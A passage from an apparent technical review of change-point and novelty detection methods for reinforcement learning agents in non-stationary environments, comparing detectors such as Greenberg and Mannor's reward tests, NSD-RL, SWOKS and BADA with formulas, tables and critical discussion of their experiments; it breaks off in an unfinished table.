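Results from DEEDEE, the detector that uses a window's mean and a measure of similarity, cast doubt on the need for a predictive model. Aljaafari and colleagues compared DEEDEE with PEDM on the correlated-noise tests of Nasvytis and colleagues. DEEDEE had the higher AUROC in 23 of 24 settings in Cartpole and Reacher. PEDM also took about 4 minutes to train, over a hundred times as long as DEEDEE.

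The Reacher results suggest why a one-step model struggles. When correlated noise affected only the observations, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87 if the correlation linked neighbouring steps, but 0.50 to 0.51 if it linked every second step. A single transition contains two consecutive observations, so it can reveal the first pattern but not the second. DEEDEE, which uses a ten-step window, scored 0.77 to 0.80 on the second pattern. This supports using a longer stretch of data, which a predictive model with memory could also do.

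PEDM did better than DEEDEE when the effects of actions changed sharply. For severe faults in Reacher that rescaled, shifted or added noise to the actions, PEDM's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99, while DEEDEE's was 0.65 to 0.72. For minor versions of the same faults, DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.73 and PEDM 0.59 to 0.62. A model of what each action does is therefore most clearly worth training when the changes are large. If the robot's steering suddenly reverses, the images may still show ordinary corridors, but the response to the steering command is obviously wrong.

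### Planning where the model is reliable

An agent can also use novelty detection before it acts, to avoid plans that its world model can't predict reliably. A planner that searches for the best imagined outcome may choose a plan because the model overestimates its outcome. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) penalize imagined states that look unlike the training data.

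Their method, WM-VAE, trains a variational autoencoder on the same images as the world model, after a fixed network has converted them into features. The planner samples many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the states each would produce. The cost of a sequence is

distance from the final state to the goal + w × (sum of reconstruction errors)

where the weight w controls how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar states. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats the process.

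Jing and Boularias tested this on simulated robot arms that push small particles, push a rope, or pick up and place a cloth. They used small training sets so that the world models would be imperfect. The table shows the distance between the final arrangement and the goal, averaged over five scenes; lower is better.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
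| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight w for each task, the penalty reduced the distance by 7% for particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. The main comparison with the planner that had no penalty uses these same figures, so it somewhat overstates the reduction a user would get without tuning w. The results for the cloth rise and fall as w increases, which suggests that five scenes are too few to measure the effect precisely.

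The penalty also discourages useful exploration. A delivery robot with a large w would avoid a new corridor even if it were the shortest route, so it would never collect the data that would make the corridor familiar. The penalty cannot reveal that the environment has changed either, because it applies to imagined states. If someone polishes the floor, the world model will still predict normal driving, and the autoencoder will not flag the plan as unusual. The robot can detect the change only by comparing the prediction with what happens when it moves.

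## Detecting changes from rewards and returns

A detector that monitors rewards misses changes that don't affect performance. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri argue in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* that a detector can ignore such changes because they matter less in practice. For example, suppose someone polishes the floor and a delivery robot's wheels start to slip, but it still makes every delivery on time. A detector with a good transition model would raise an alarm, though the robot's operator may not care about the slipping.

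Greenberg and Mannor make the strongest case for this approach. They consider an agent that has finished training and runs with a fixed policy, so its rewards are a sequence of random numbers. A detector can test that sequence without modeling the environment, accessing the policy, or assuming that the environment is Markov. The detector runs outside the agent, so errors in the agent's world model can't affect it. It can also detect a change in the reward function, which a detector that uses only observations can't do while the policy is fixed.

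### Weighting rewards by their covariance

The obvious test, which compares the mean reward of recent episodes with the mean in the reference data, wastes information when some steps are much noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor instead treat the T rewards of an episode as one vector X and estimate its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ from reference episodes. Episodes must be independent of each other, but rewards within an episode can be correlated and have different means and variances.

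Their uniform test looks for a change that lowers every expected reward by the same amount. Its score is

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a vector of ones, and the test rejects if s is below a threshold. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian, no test with the same false positive rate has more power, whatever the size of the fall. Without the Gaussian assumption, the test is still at least as powerful as the plain mean when there are many episodes. The squared power gain over the plain mean is

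G² = (1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ 1) / T²

Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with variances of 1 and 100, so their weights are 1 and 0.01. If both expected rewards fall by 1, the plain sum falls by 2, which is only 0.2 of its standard deviation. The weighted sum falls by 1.01, or about one standard deviation. G² is 1.01 × 101 / 4, or about 25.5, so the plain mean needs about 25 times as many episodes for the same power. The plain mean also needs more episodes than a test that ignores the noisy reward.

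Correlations also affect the weights. If the two rewards had a correlation of 0.5, the weights would be 1.27 and −0.05. The negative weight subtracts some of the noise that the rewards share.

Many changes affect only part of an episode. For these, Greenberg and Mannor propose a partial test, which assumes that a fraction p of the steps get worse, without assuming which ones. The test multiplies X − μ by Σ⁻¹ and adds up only the lowest pT entries of the result.

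### Setting the threshold by resampling episodes

A deployed detector repeats its test several times per episode, so it needs a threshold that limits false alarms over a whole run. Greenberg and Mannor set it with a procedure called BFAR, which needs only the reference data:

1. BFAR draws whole episodes at random from the reference data, with replacement, and joins them into an artificial history in which nothing changes.
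2. It runs the detector along this history. Each test produces a p-value, which is roughly the share of unchanged samples that score as low as the current data.
3. It records the smallest p-value in the history.
4. It repeats these steps many times, then chooses the threshold that the smallest p-value falls below in 5% of the histories.

The resulting threshold accounts for both correlated rewards and overlapping tests, so it is less conservative than a Bonferroni correction. BFAR can also run several tests at once, for example one on the last 3 episodes and another on the last 30.

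Each p-value must be computed from enough samples. With B samples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). If more than 5% of the artificial histories reach that minimum, the threshold equals the minimum and the detector can never raise an alarm. Increasing B solves this problem.

The method can be used even if the agent doesn't reset. Greenberg and Mannor note that recordings from other copies of the same system can serve as reference episodes. For example, a company with a fleet of delivery robots could treat each robot's working day as one episode.

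### Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Greenberg and Mannor trained agents to balance a pendulum, run as a simulated cheetah and walk as a simulated humanoid, then froze the policies. They compared their tests with the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which looks for any change in a mean vector. They set BFAR to allow false alarms in 5% of runs, each lasting 30 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid and 50 in HalfCheetah. The measured rates were close to 5% for all the tests. In HalfCheetah, that is roughly one false alarm per thousand episodes, or per million steps.

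One of the changes was a higher control cost, the penalty for using force. The new tests detected it in every run in all three environments, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests mostly missed it. In Pendulum, the plain mean failed to detect even a tripled control cost. Its reward variance differs by a factor of up to 100,000 between steps, so a few noisy steps dominate the mean. In HalfCheetah, where the later steps are noisier, the standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten full episodes.

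The weighted score can differ from the return, however. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, their tests could raise an alarm even though the mean reward had risen, because rewards fell at some heavily weighted steps. They see this as an early warning of larger changes, but it also means that a weighted test can't be relied on to detect only changes that lower the return.

A longer pole caused the opposite problem, with some rewards falling while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. In the two-reward example, if the quiet reward rises by 0.1 and the noisy one falls by 5, the total falls by 4.9 but the weighted score rises by 0.05. The uniform test can't detect such a change, and in Pendulum the weights were too unequal for the partial test to help.

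Running the plain mean alongside the partial test solved the problem. This mixed test did not perform much worse than its best component in any scenario. (The paper's main text also includes Hotelling's test in the mixture, but its appendix does not.) The mixture is probably the best choice for a user who doesn't know which rewards will change.

The tests need a fair amount of reference data. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 episodes per environment. In HalfCheetah, however, 300 episodes were enough to control false alarms when each episode's 1,000 rewards were averaged into 40 values.

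### Monitoring a policy that is still learning

If the policy is still learning, its returns change even when the environment does not. Canonaco and colleagues designed NSD-RL, published in 2020, to separate the two effects. It compares the data from one training iteration with data from ten iterations earlier by estimating what a third policy, μ, would have earned in each. To do this, it uses importance sampling, which multiplies each reward by

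w = Π μ(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the policy that collected the data and the product covers the steps up to that reward. The transition probabilities cancel, so NSD-RL doesn't need to know them. If the environment is unchanged, both estimates have the same expected value.

The method chooses a μ close to both learned policies, since otherwise a few episodes get very large weights. If the policies choose an action with probabilities p and q, the best μ chooses it with probability proportional to pq/(p + q). For example, if the robot turned left at a junction 90% of the time before and 50% of the time now, μ turns left 79% of the time. In a toy problem with a single state, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 4.6% with the best μ and 17% with a poor one.

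In the toy problem, the test never rejected the null hypothesis when the two learned policies were very far apart, so it would probably miss real changes in that case too. NSD-RL therefore starts monitoring only once the policy has converged, and lowers the learning rate to 0.00001 while it monitors.

A CUSUM then combines the test results. It adds 1 when a test rejects and subtracts 1 otherwise, never falls below zero, and raises an alarm at 3. If each test has a false positive rate of 5%, the formula that Canonaco and colleagues give implies an average of about 8,000 tests before a false alarm. At a rate of 17%, the average would be only about 220.

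In the experiments, a growing offset distorted the velocity in Pendulum and Mountain Car. NSD-RL detected the change in all 50 runs of each setting, with no false alarms. Mean delays were 3.7 to 4.8 iterations, or about 370 to 480 episodes. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because each setting included only about 1,000 tests before the change.

The timing of the changes also favoured the detector. NSD-RL divides training into windows of 20 iterations and compares the second half of each window with the first. The changes began at the start of a second half, so all ten tests compared old data with new. If an abrupt change came at the start of a window, both halves would contain only new data and NSD-RL would miss it. An abrupt change could begin at any of the 20 iterations in a window, but for five of these, fewer than three tests would compare old data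 with new, which is normally too few to raise an alarm.

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) describes a simpler method for an agent that keeps a table of action values. The agent learns the normal reward statistics as it trains, monitors the reward at each step, and resets the table after an alarm.

### Testing recorded data for a change in action values

When learning relies entirely on existing records, such as those from a finished medical study, an analyst needs to know which records still describe the present environment. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the optimal action values have changed. The optimal value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It depends on the transition and reward functions but not on the policy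 that collected the data, so a change in that policy doesn't count as a change in the environment.

For each candidate change point, the test estimates Q separately from the data before and after it. The test statistic is

max over v of √(v(1 − v)) × average |Q_before − Q_after|

where v is the fraction of the period before the candidate, and the average covers the recorded states and actions. The test skips candidates near either end because too little data lies on one side. To obtain a p-value, it multiplies the errors of the fitted values by random numbers, which simulates how much the estimates would differ if nothing had changed.

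Li and colleagues apply the test to longer and longer stretches of data that end at the present. When a stretch fails, they keep the longest one that passed and learn a policy from it. In simulations, the false positive rate was generally close to the intended 5%. In one, however, the test rejected too often when the stretch began exactly at the change. The first few states after the change still reflected the old environment, and the estimated change points clustered around step 30 instead of the correct step 25.

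Li and colleagues also used data from the 2018 Intern Health Study, which sent activity messages to medical interns' phones in randomly chosen weeks. The interns might have become less responsive to the messages over time. The researchers used the first 22 weeks of data to learn policies for sending messages, and the last four to estimate how many steps per day the interns would take under each policy.

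For emergency medicine, the test found a change, and using only later data improved the estimate by about 130 to 170 steps per day, or roughly 2%. For family practice, the test found no change and used all the data. For pediatrics, discarding the older data lowered the estimate by about 40 to 110 steps. The interns' behaviour there probably changed twice, the second time back to something like its original pattern, so the discarded data were still useful. A correctly detected change is therefore not always a good reason to discard earlier data.

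A change in Q doesn't always require a new policy. If every reward rises by 1, all the action values rise by 1/(1 − γ), but the best action in each state stays the same.

### Estimating the cost of a change

Once a detector has found a change, the agent must still decide whether to respond. It can estimate the harm from the Wasserstein distance between the tasks before and after the change. Birkbeck and colleagues use this distance as a stand-in for lost return, and call such a stand-in a change-induced regret proxy (CHIRP). The distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one task's distribution of next states and rewards into the other's. If a command always moves the robot 1 metre on the dry floor and 0.7 metres on the polished one, the distance for that command is 0.3.

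The distance depends on the choice of units. If the same slip were measured in centimetres, it would give a distance of 30 and far outweigh a drop in reward from 10 to 0. The distance is also the same for a change and its reverse, even though one often does more harm than the other. Closing a corridor blocks any route through it, but opening one leaves the old detour as usable as before.

Sampling makes the distance quick to estimate. In the small grid world, 15 state-action pairs gave a good approximation to the result from 1,296. For the simulated robot arms, an estimate took about ten seconds per pair of tasks. Both estimates required placing the simulator in chosen states and trying the same actions in each task. A real robot usually can't do this, so Birkbeck and colleagues suggest using the transitions it collects in normal operation.

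When the task changed at random among ten robot-arm tasks, their agent with one policy per group of similar tasks succeeded 79.7% of the time. An agent that learned by trial and error which policy to use for each task succeeded 64.7% of the time, and a single SAC policy 64.9%. The distance was therefore accurate enough to guide policy sharing. Using it to decide whether to respond to an alarm would require calibrating it for each environment, because the robot arms failed completely at much smaller distances than the grid-world agent did.

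### Are rewards too slow and too noisy?

Some researchers, including Zollicoffer and colleagues, object to reward monitoring because rewards arrive too late. The problem is worst when rewards are sparse. Suppose the delivery robot is rewarded only for on-time deliveries, and a polished floor reduces the on-time share from 95% to 80%. Each delivery then provides about 0.14 nats of evidence. With one false alarm per 10,000 deliveries, the first-order rule gives a delay of about 66 deliveries, or nearly a week at ten a day. A CUSUM on transition errors could detect the same change after about 15 steps on the polished floor.

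Rewards also don't show the cause of a problem. Deliveries may be late because of a slippery floor, a broken lift or a moved drop-off point, and each needs a different response. Testing states as well as rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) does, can provide some information about the cause.

Greenberg and Mannor argue that an external monitor with few assumptions is still necessary, because robust agents and model-based detectors can fail when their assumptions don't hold. Their tests can raise an alarm partway through an episode. This works well in their environments, which give an informative reward at every step, but it doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards.

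Noise also makes changes harder to detect when agents are still learning. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) studied two agents that learn together. One sees the colour of a goal and sends messages, and the other uses those messages to find the goal. After 20,000 episodes, the experimenters moved the reward to a different landmark.

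Their detectors compare the latest ten values with earlier ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They tried raw returns, an average of the last eight returns, and PPR, which measures how sharply that average is changing. The table shows means over three runs. The last column is the 20,000 episodes before the change divided by the number of alarms.

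| Input to the test | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Episodes per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 | – |
| Average of eight returns | 104 | 298 | 67 |
| PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 1,870 |

With averaged returns, the alarms after the change may well be accidental, because the detection delay, though apparently the shortest, is longer than the usual wait for a false alarm. Averaging probably causes many of the false alarms, because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns and the test assumes independent data. With raw returns, the threshold is so strict that the test detects a change only when the latest ten values barely overlap with the earlier ones, which is rare when returns are noisy.

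PPR's delay is much shorter than its typical wait for a false alarm, so it probably did respond to the change. However, there were only three runs, and Saberi Khomami and Vassileva acknowledge that the delay varied greatly between them. The current evidence for reward monitoring is much stronger for a frozen policy with frequent rewards than for agents that are still learning from noisy returns.

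### Isolating a changed reward function

A fall in the return could come from a change in any part of the environment, but reward errors test the reward function directly. The reward model of Steinparz and colleagues predicts the reward r from the current observation and action, and its error is

½(r̂ − r)²

where r̂ is the predicted reward. If the robot expects 10 for leaving a parcel at reception and receives 0, the error is 50. If it makes fewer deliveries because a corridor is closed, its return falls, but each delivery still earns 10 and the error stays near zero.

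Monitoring the reward prediction error separately also makes smaller changes in reward detectable. MBCD combines this error with the errors in predicting the next state, so a change in reward alone had to reach 7.3 standard deviations to be detected in Half-Cheetah. With the same settings, a separate sum for the reward error would detect shifts as small as 1.7 standard deviations.

The separation is imperfect if the reward depends on where the agent ends up. Suppose the robot is one step from the drop-off point when its wheels slip. The model predicts a reward of 10 from the current position and action, but the robot doesn't arrive and gets nothing. The reward error rises even though the reward function hasn't changed. Also giving the model the next observation would fix this, because that observation shows that the robot hasn't arrived.

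Steinparz and colleagues use the error as an exploration bonus, not as an alarm with a threshold, so their experiments don't establish a false alarm rate. An alarm would need to accumulate errors quickly, because a reward model that keeps training will learn the new rewards and its errors will shrink again.

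## Testing observations, actions and rewards together

Suppose the delivery robot visits reception and the mail room equally often, but only deliveries to reception earn a reward. If the reward moves to the mail room, the robot still sees the same places and half its deliveries still earn a reward. A detector that tests observations and rewards separately misses this change. Detecting it requires testing which observations come with a reward.

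The data also depend on the policy. The same change would look different in the data of a robot that only ever goes to reception, because its rewards would stop. Dick and colleagues argue that changes in the transition or reward function are detectable only in combination with a policy. On this view, a lifelong agent should recognise a task by the joint data that a particular policy produces in it. The agent doesn't need a model of the environment to do this, but it must keep track of which policy produced which data.

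### Context Q-learning

An early version of this approach, in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, works for small environments with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent records the current state s, the reward and the next state s′. If the policy π stays fixed for long enough, the pair of states appears with probability

p(s, s′) = d(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

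where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s under π. The policy therefore affects both how often the agent is in s and where it goes next.

The method, Context Q-learning, applies a general change-point test called ODCP to these records. It keeps a separate table of action values for each task and switches tables when the test finds a change. The tables preserve what the agent learned about earlier tasks, but the agent must know the order of the tasks in advance. If the order is A, B, A, B, a single missed change would leave the agent updating the wrong table from then on.

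In one experiment, the task changed at step 1,000 of 2,000. Over 20 runs, the average estimate of the change point was step 1,001 with one exploration rule and step 987 with another. These figures show how accurately the test locates a change in recorded data, not how soon it would raise an alarm. In a separate experiment with known task models, every change point the test reported was within 50 steps of a real one, but it found only 75% of the real ones.

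Context Q-learning earned 27% more reward than ordinary Q-learning when the task changed once. When two tasks alternated over four periods, its advantage was only 9%, and the results varied widely between runs. The smaller advantage is a little surprising, since keeping separate tables should help most when tasks return.

### The sliced Wasserstein distance

Dick and colleagues' detector, SWOKS, extends the approach to neural networks and doesn't require information about the order of the tasks. The name stands for Sliced Wasserstein Online Kolmogorov–Smirnov, after a distance and a statistical test.

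SWOKS uses a version of the Wasserstein distance from the previous section, the cost of the cheapest way to pair up two batches of n points, A and B:

W(A, B) = min over pairings σ of √( Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − b_σ(i)‖² )

Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance remains informative when the two batches don't overlap at all. Computing it requires finding the pairing of points with the smallest total distance, which is slow for large batches in many dimensions. In one dimension, it only requires sorting both batches and pairing their points in order. The sliced Wasserstein distance therefore projects the points onto many directions, sorts them along each one, and averages the resulting distances.

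For example, each delivery can be a point whose first coordinate is the place (0 for reception, 1 for the mail room) and whose second is the reward (0 or 1). Before the reward moves, two deliveries, one to each place, give the points (0, 1) and (1, 0). After it moves, they give (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Direction | Before, sorted | After, sorted | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
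| Reward | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (Place + reward)/√2 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1.41 | 1 |
| (Place − reward)/√2 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The change appears along both diagonals but not in either coordinate alone. The average is 0.5 over these four directions and about 0.53 over all directions.

### How SWOKS detects a change

SWOKS forms a vector at each step by joining the action, the reward and the features that the agent's network computes from the observation. It multiplies the reward by the square root of the number of features, because otherwise the reward, as a single number, would have little influence on the distance. With 100 features, the factor is 10, so a difference of 1 in the reward counts as much as a difference of 1 in every feature.

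The test then works as follows:

1. Every 240 steps, SWOKS computes the sliced Wasserstein distance between the latest 240 vectors and 240 vectors from 30,000 steps earlier.
2. It multiplies an older set of 125 distances by a correction factor β, normally 1.1.
3. It compares the latest 125 distances with this older set, using a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
4. If the p-value is below α = 0.001, it declares a change.

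The second set of distances is necessary because two random batches from the same task are never exactly alike. The older distances show how large the normal differences are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and the one-sided version responds only if the recent distances are larger. For samples of m and n distances, it rejects if the largest gap between the cumulative distributions exceeds

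√( −½ (m + n) ln(α/2) / (mn) )

With 125 distances in each sample, the gap must exceed 0.247. Each new distance can widen the gap by at most 1/125, so if the two samples matched before the change, SWOKS needs at least 31 new distances to detect it. At one distance every 240 steps, this takes about 7,400 steps even for a very large change. MBCD, which tests the errors of learned models at every step, needed only a few steps to detect changes in its own experiments. SWOKS may also miss a change that it doesn't detect within about 30,000 steps, because by then both batches come from the new task and the distances fall back to their normal level.

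The vector leaves out the next observation, so the test can miss some changes in dynamics. Suppose a robot in a circular corridor drives clockwise or anticlockwise at random, and someone rewires it so that each command sends it the opposite way. It still visits every spot equally often with each command, so the distribution of SWOKS's vectors stays the same. Context Q-learning would miss this change too, because it records the next state but not the action, and moves in both directions remain equally common. If the robot were heading for a goal, it would end up in different places after the change, and either method might detect it.

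### The correction factor

SWOKS keeps testing for as long as the agent runs. If it tests after every new distance, it runs more than 4,000 tests per million steps. At a significance level of 0.001, about four of those would reject by chance. Since the Bonferroni correction doesn't work for an unlimited number of tests, Dick and colleagues chose β by trial and error in preliminary experiments.

The factor β is there so that the test does not respond to small increases in the distances. Suppose the distances are normally about 1.0, rise to 1.05 as the policy improves, and rise to 1.3 in a new task. With β = 1.1, the threshold is 1.1, so the test detects the new task but not the improvement. With β = 1.4, it detects neither.

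In an experiment on four tasks that differ only in reward, SWOKS with β = 1.4 labelled all four as the first task. Raising β therefore reduces false alarms but causes more missed changes, though Dick and colleagues did not measure either error rate for any value of β. The significance level of 0.001 is not the false alarm rate, because β makes the test stricter and a changing policy makes false alarms more likely. Dick and colleagues suggest that users could tune SWOKS to a desired error rate, but this would first require measuring how the error rates vary with β.

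SWOKS also waits before it starts testing a new task. Dick and colleagues used a 100,000-step wait in one environment, as well as the 50,000-step wait described earlier.

### Rollback and re-detection

Between a change and the alarm, the agent trains its old policy on data from the new task, which can badly damage the policy if the delay lasts thousands of steps. To limit this, SWOKS saves a copy of the policy every 50 training iterations. After an alarm, it discards the current version and stores a saved copy as the policy for the old task. It keeps the last two copies, in case it saved the latest one after the change. The agent loses anything it learned about the old task after saving the copy it restores, and a false alarm causes this loss too.

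The agent must then decide whether it has seen the new task before. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats detecting changes and identifying tasks as separate problems, but SWOKS attempts both. Since each task's stored data came from a particular policy, the agent must rerun that policy for a fair comparison. It tries its stored policies in turn and adopts a policy, along with its task label, if the new data don't differ significantly from that policy's old data. If the data differ significantly for every policy, it creates a new task. Each policy is a mask that selects parts of one fixed network, so the agent can switch between policies easily.

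A match of this kind is weak evidence that two tasks are the same, because a statistical test can fail to find a difference between distributions that do differ. Dick and colleagues accept this and argue that it is reasonable to treat indistinguishable tasks as one. But tasks may be indistinguishable only because the agent has collected too little data or because β is too high. The search also stops at the first match, so a later task can be merged into an earlier one.

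Re-detection takes longer as the agent learns more tasks. If SWOKS uses the same formula with 125 stored distances, it needs at least four new distances, or 960 steps, to rule out one policy. Ruling out ten would take nearly 10,000 steps, and the robot would mostly run the wrong policies during that time.

Dick and colleagues argue that this drawback comes from the problem and not from their method. If a reward could be in any of four corners and nothing visible indicates which, the agent has to visit the corners. This argument applies to tasks that differ only in reward. If tasks look different, the agent could first compare observations and then run only the most likely policies.

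### Results on three benchmarks

The clearest test of the approach uses the CT-graph, a tree of images in which the agent chooses a branch at each fork. Four tasks had the same images and transitions, but each rewarded a different end point. The agent faced the four tasks in order and then all of them again. In five runs, SWOKS appeared to learn all four. TFCL, a method that trains one policy without detecting changes, could not maintain performance on all of them.

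This comparison measures the benefit of separate policies more than the quality of detection. The four tasks require different actions for the same images, so a single policy with no information about the current task can't be optimal for all of them. A better comparison would give another detector the same set of masks.

The three tasks in Minigrid, a grid world, had walls in different places. The agent sees only part of the grid, so some views are identical across tasks. In only two runs, SWOKS learned the first two tasks but not the third, although it recognised the third as a separate task. In one case it also mistook the second task for the first, without any loss of reward. As in the merging at β = 1.4, a later task received an earlier label.

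The third benchmark was Half-Cheetah, with five runs and four tasks: normal running, faulty joints, a headwind and a target speed raised from 1.5 to 2.0. Alegre and colleagues, who designed the tasks, classify the new target speed as a change in reward, but Dick and colleagues describe all of these as changes in dynamics.

SWOKS and MBCD both created new policies as tasks changed, while 3RL, which uses one policy with a memory, settled on behavior that worked fairly well on all of them. Sharing a model between similar tasks lowered MBCD's reward, as described earlier. But MBCD also ran without the simulated transitions it normally trains on, so the result doesn't show that SWOKS is better than full MBCD.

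Each Half-Cheetah task lasted 40,000 steps, which is shorter than both the 50,000-step wait and the 60,000 steps that the two sets of 125 distances would span. Dick and colleagues don't explain how SWOKS could detect a change within a task under these settings. They also don't report detection delays or false alarm rates for any benchmark. The experiments show that joint data can separate tasks with different rewards, but they give little evidence of how reliably SWOKS does so.

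### Alternatives to running every policy

One way to avoid running each stored policy is to summarise each task's data as a vector. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025) does this by finding how to move a fixed set of reference points onto a batch of states, actions and rewards with the least total movement, and using the result as the task's vector. Agents that use the same reference points can compare tasks and share policies.

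*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of SWOKS's developers, uses these vectors to choose stored policies when a new task begins. The agent scores each earlier task's similarity to the new one and starts from a weighted combination of the policies from the most similar tasks. The similarity scores had a correlation of 0.67 with how much an earlier policy helped on CT-graph tasks, and 0.48 on Minigrid tasks. When the agent chose earlier policies at random, its average performance during training on the CT-graph fell from 0.94 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

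These results show that joint data can identify useful policies without running them all, but they don't solve the re-detection problem. The agent is told when each task begins, and Nath and colleagues leave detecting changes to future work. Their method also looks for related tasks, not identical ones. In both environments, some groups of tasks had different observations, which made them easier to tell apart. If tasks differ only in the location of a reward that the agent hasn't found yet, the new data contain no evidence about which task it is.

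Another way to remove the policy's influence is to perform the same actions every time. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) tested this on Half-Cheetah in three environments with different physics. The robot changed its gait every four episodes, whether or not the environment had changed. To succeed, a detector had to confirm both environment changes within five episodes, raise no false alarms, and consistently give each environment its own label.

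A detector based on learned transition models succeeded in none of 30 runs. It confirmed an average of 26 changes per run, about 24 of them false. Even when the robot kept the same gait throughout, the detector confirmed 16. A detector that sent a fixed signal to the joints and measured the response succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. The failure of the transition models suggests that any detector whose data depend on the policy may have the same problem, though a different model might have done better. The fixed-signal method detects only changes in physics, and it requires resetting the robot to play the signal.

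Vicco Zarate and Vicco also found that recognising a task isn't enough to choose the best stored policy. In a cart-and-pole task, an agent that simply used the highest-ranked policy for the recognised environment succeeded 59% of the time. The success rate was 83% for an agent that combined the detector's evidence with the returns it was getting, probably in part because it could abandon a policy that wasn't working.

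### Detecting shifts in behaviour

SWOKS compares individual steps, but a change may be clearer in a longer stretch of behaviour. For example, a robot that leaves a flat path for rough ground may change its speed, direction and acceleration together. BADA, the method in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), therefore compares whole sequences of states, actions and rewards. It uses a neural network to turn the sequences into vectors, then computes the Wasserstein distance between the vectors from the current training round and those from the previous one.

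BADA uses a permutation test to decide whether the distance is too large. It pools the vectors from both rounds, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and measures the distance again. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. For example, if the values are 1, 2 and 3 in one round and 7, 8 and 9 in the next, only 2 of the 20 possible splits give a distance that large, so the p-value is 0.1. With only three values per round, the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however large the change.

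The user has to choose a significance level for this test, although Liu and colleagues present it as having no manually set threshold. A level of 0.05 would mean about one false alarm every 20 rounds. More importantly, the test's guarantee covers changes in behaviour, whether or not the environment changed. An alarm would therefore count as correct even if only the policy had improved between two rounds. Comparing only neighbouring rounds limits this problem but makes gradual drift harder to detect.

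The experiments use ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect detector. The reward-based method compares recent rewards with longer-term ones. ODCP is the test that Context Q-learning uses.

| Scenario | What changes | BADA | Reward-based | ODCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Lighting and wall textures | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
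| Health gathering | Appearance of the medical kits | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Deadly corridor | Number of enemies | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Defend the line | Map and position to defend | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

BADA had the highest score in every scenario. When it used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance, its scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.70. But most of the changes were visible on screen and none affected the reward alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the actions and rewards add to the information in the images.

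BADA detected changes less accurately when they were more frequent. In the basic scenario, its F1 score fell from 0.89 with two changes to 0.78 with four and 0.56 with nine. A score of 0.56 could mean, for instance, that the detector found five of the nine changes and raised four false alarms. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to policies that hadn't settled, and so still behaved erratically, when the next change came.

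After an alarm, BADA adds a term to the training objective instead of storing the old policy. The term pushes the policy away from its earlier behaviour, more strongly after a larger change. This can speed up learning when the old behaviour no longer works, but after a false alarm it pushes the agent away from a good policy.

Liu's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, also describes a detector based on the joint distribution of states and actions. Because such a detector doesn't use rewards, it can't detect a change in reward until the policy changes in response.

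### Agents that learn together

When several agents learn together, each one's data depend on the policies of all the others, which makes joint data harder to interpret. For example, if one delivery robot learns a new route, another may find a familiar corridor blocked, although the building's rules haven't changed. Re-detection could also take longer, because two robots with four stored policies each have 16 combinations to try, unless they store their policies in matching pairs.

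Saberi Khomami and Vassileva avoid this difficulty by monitoring only the return that their two agents share. Their detector, PPR, first averages the last eight returns to get R̄. It then tracks how sharply this average changes from one episode to the next:

V ← b(R̄ − previous R̄)² + (1 − b)V

The factor b, normally 2/3, controls how much weight the latest change gets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test from the previous section then runs on V.

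Besides the reward change in the previous section, they tested a change in the colours of the landmarks. After the colour change, the speaker, which sees the goal's colour, had to agree on new messages with its partner. This had little effect on the return. The table shows how PPR responded under different settings, averaged over three runs. It counts false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change.

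| Setting | Delay in episodes | False alarms | Episodes per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
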